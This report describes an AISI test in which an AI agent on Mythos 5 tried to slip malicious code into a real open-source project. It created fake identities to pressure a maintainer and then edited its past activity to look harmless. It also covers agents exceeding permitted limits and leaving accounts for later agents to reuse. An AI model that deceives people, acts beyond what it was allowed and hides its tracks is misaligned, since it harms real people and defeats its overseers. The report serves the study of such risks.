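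One agent, running on Mythos 5, tried to solve the challenge by getting malicious code into a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

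This was a tiny operation, but the model planned more of it than Claude is known to have planned in spring 2025. AISI set the goal of solving the challenge. The agent itself decided to influence a maintainer, chose whom to approach, and created and used the identities. It also directed several of them at the same person, which is when pretending to be independent could matter most.

The conditions of the test made this behaviour more likely. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. But agents also exceeded those limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional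 scenario. The agent may have treated the maintainer as part of the exercise.

How often a model would do this is also unknown. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 runs, which covered seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the actions weren't attempts to pose as people. If only one Mythos 5 run involved fake identities, the rate was about 2%, but with so few runs, the true rate on the same task could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 12%. The rate in ordinary use could be very different.

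The episode reveals a weakness in using refusals as evidence of safety. Claude models refuse an assignment to run an astroturfing campaign because the assignment is openly harmful. Nobody asked this agent to invent people. It chose that deception as a method for a different task, so it had no such request to refuse. A refusal rate close to 100% is therefore weak evidence of whether a model will create personas on its own initiative when they seem useful.

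The agents also coordinated to some extent without a central planner. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts, so an online identity could outlast the agent that created it, much as a stored persona can pass from one model to another in an influence operation.

Most of what is known about the incident comes from AISI. Scientific American reported on it, but AISI declined the magazine's interview requests. GitHub, the website where the agent proposed its code, confirmed to AISI that some of the activity had broken its rules. AISI plans an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models.

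The maintainer's refusal is encouraging for software projects with careful reviewers, but it is weak evidence about how well fake crowds can change opinions, because a maintainer can inspect the code however many people recommend it. A councillor has no equally direct way to check a claim by several invented commuters that a toll bridge will pay for itself.
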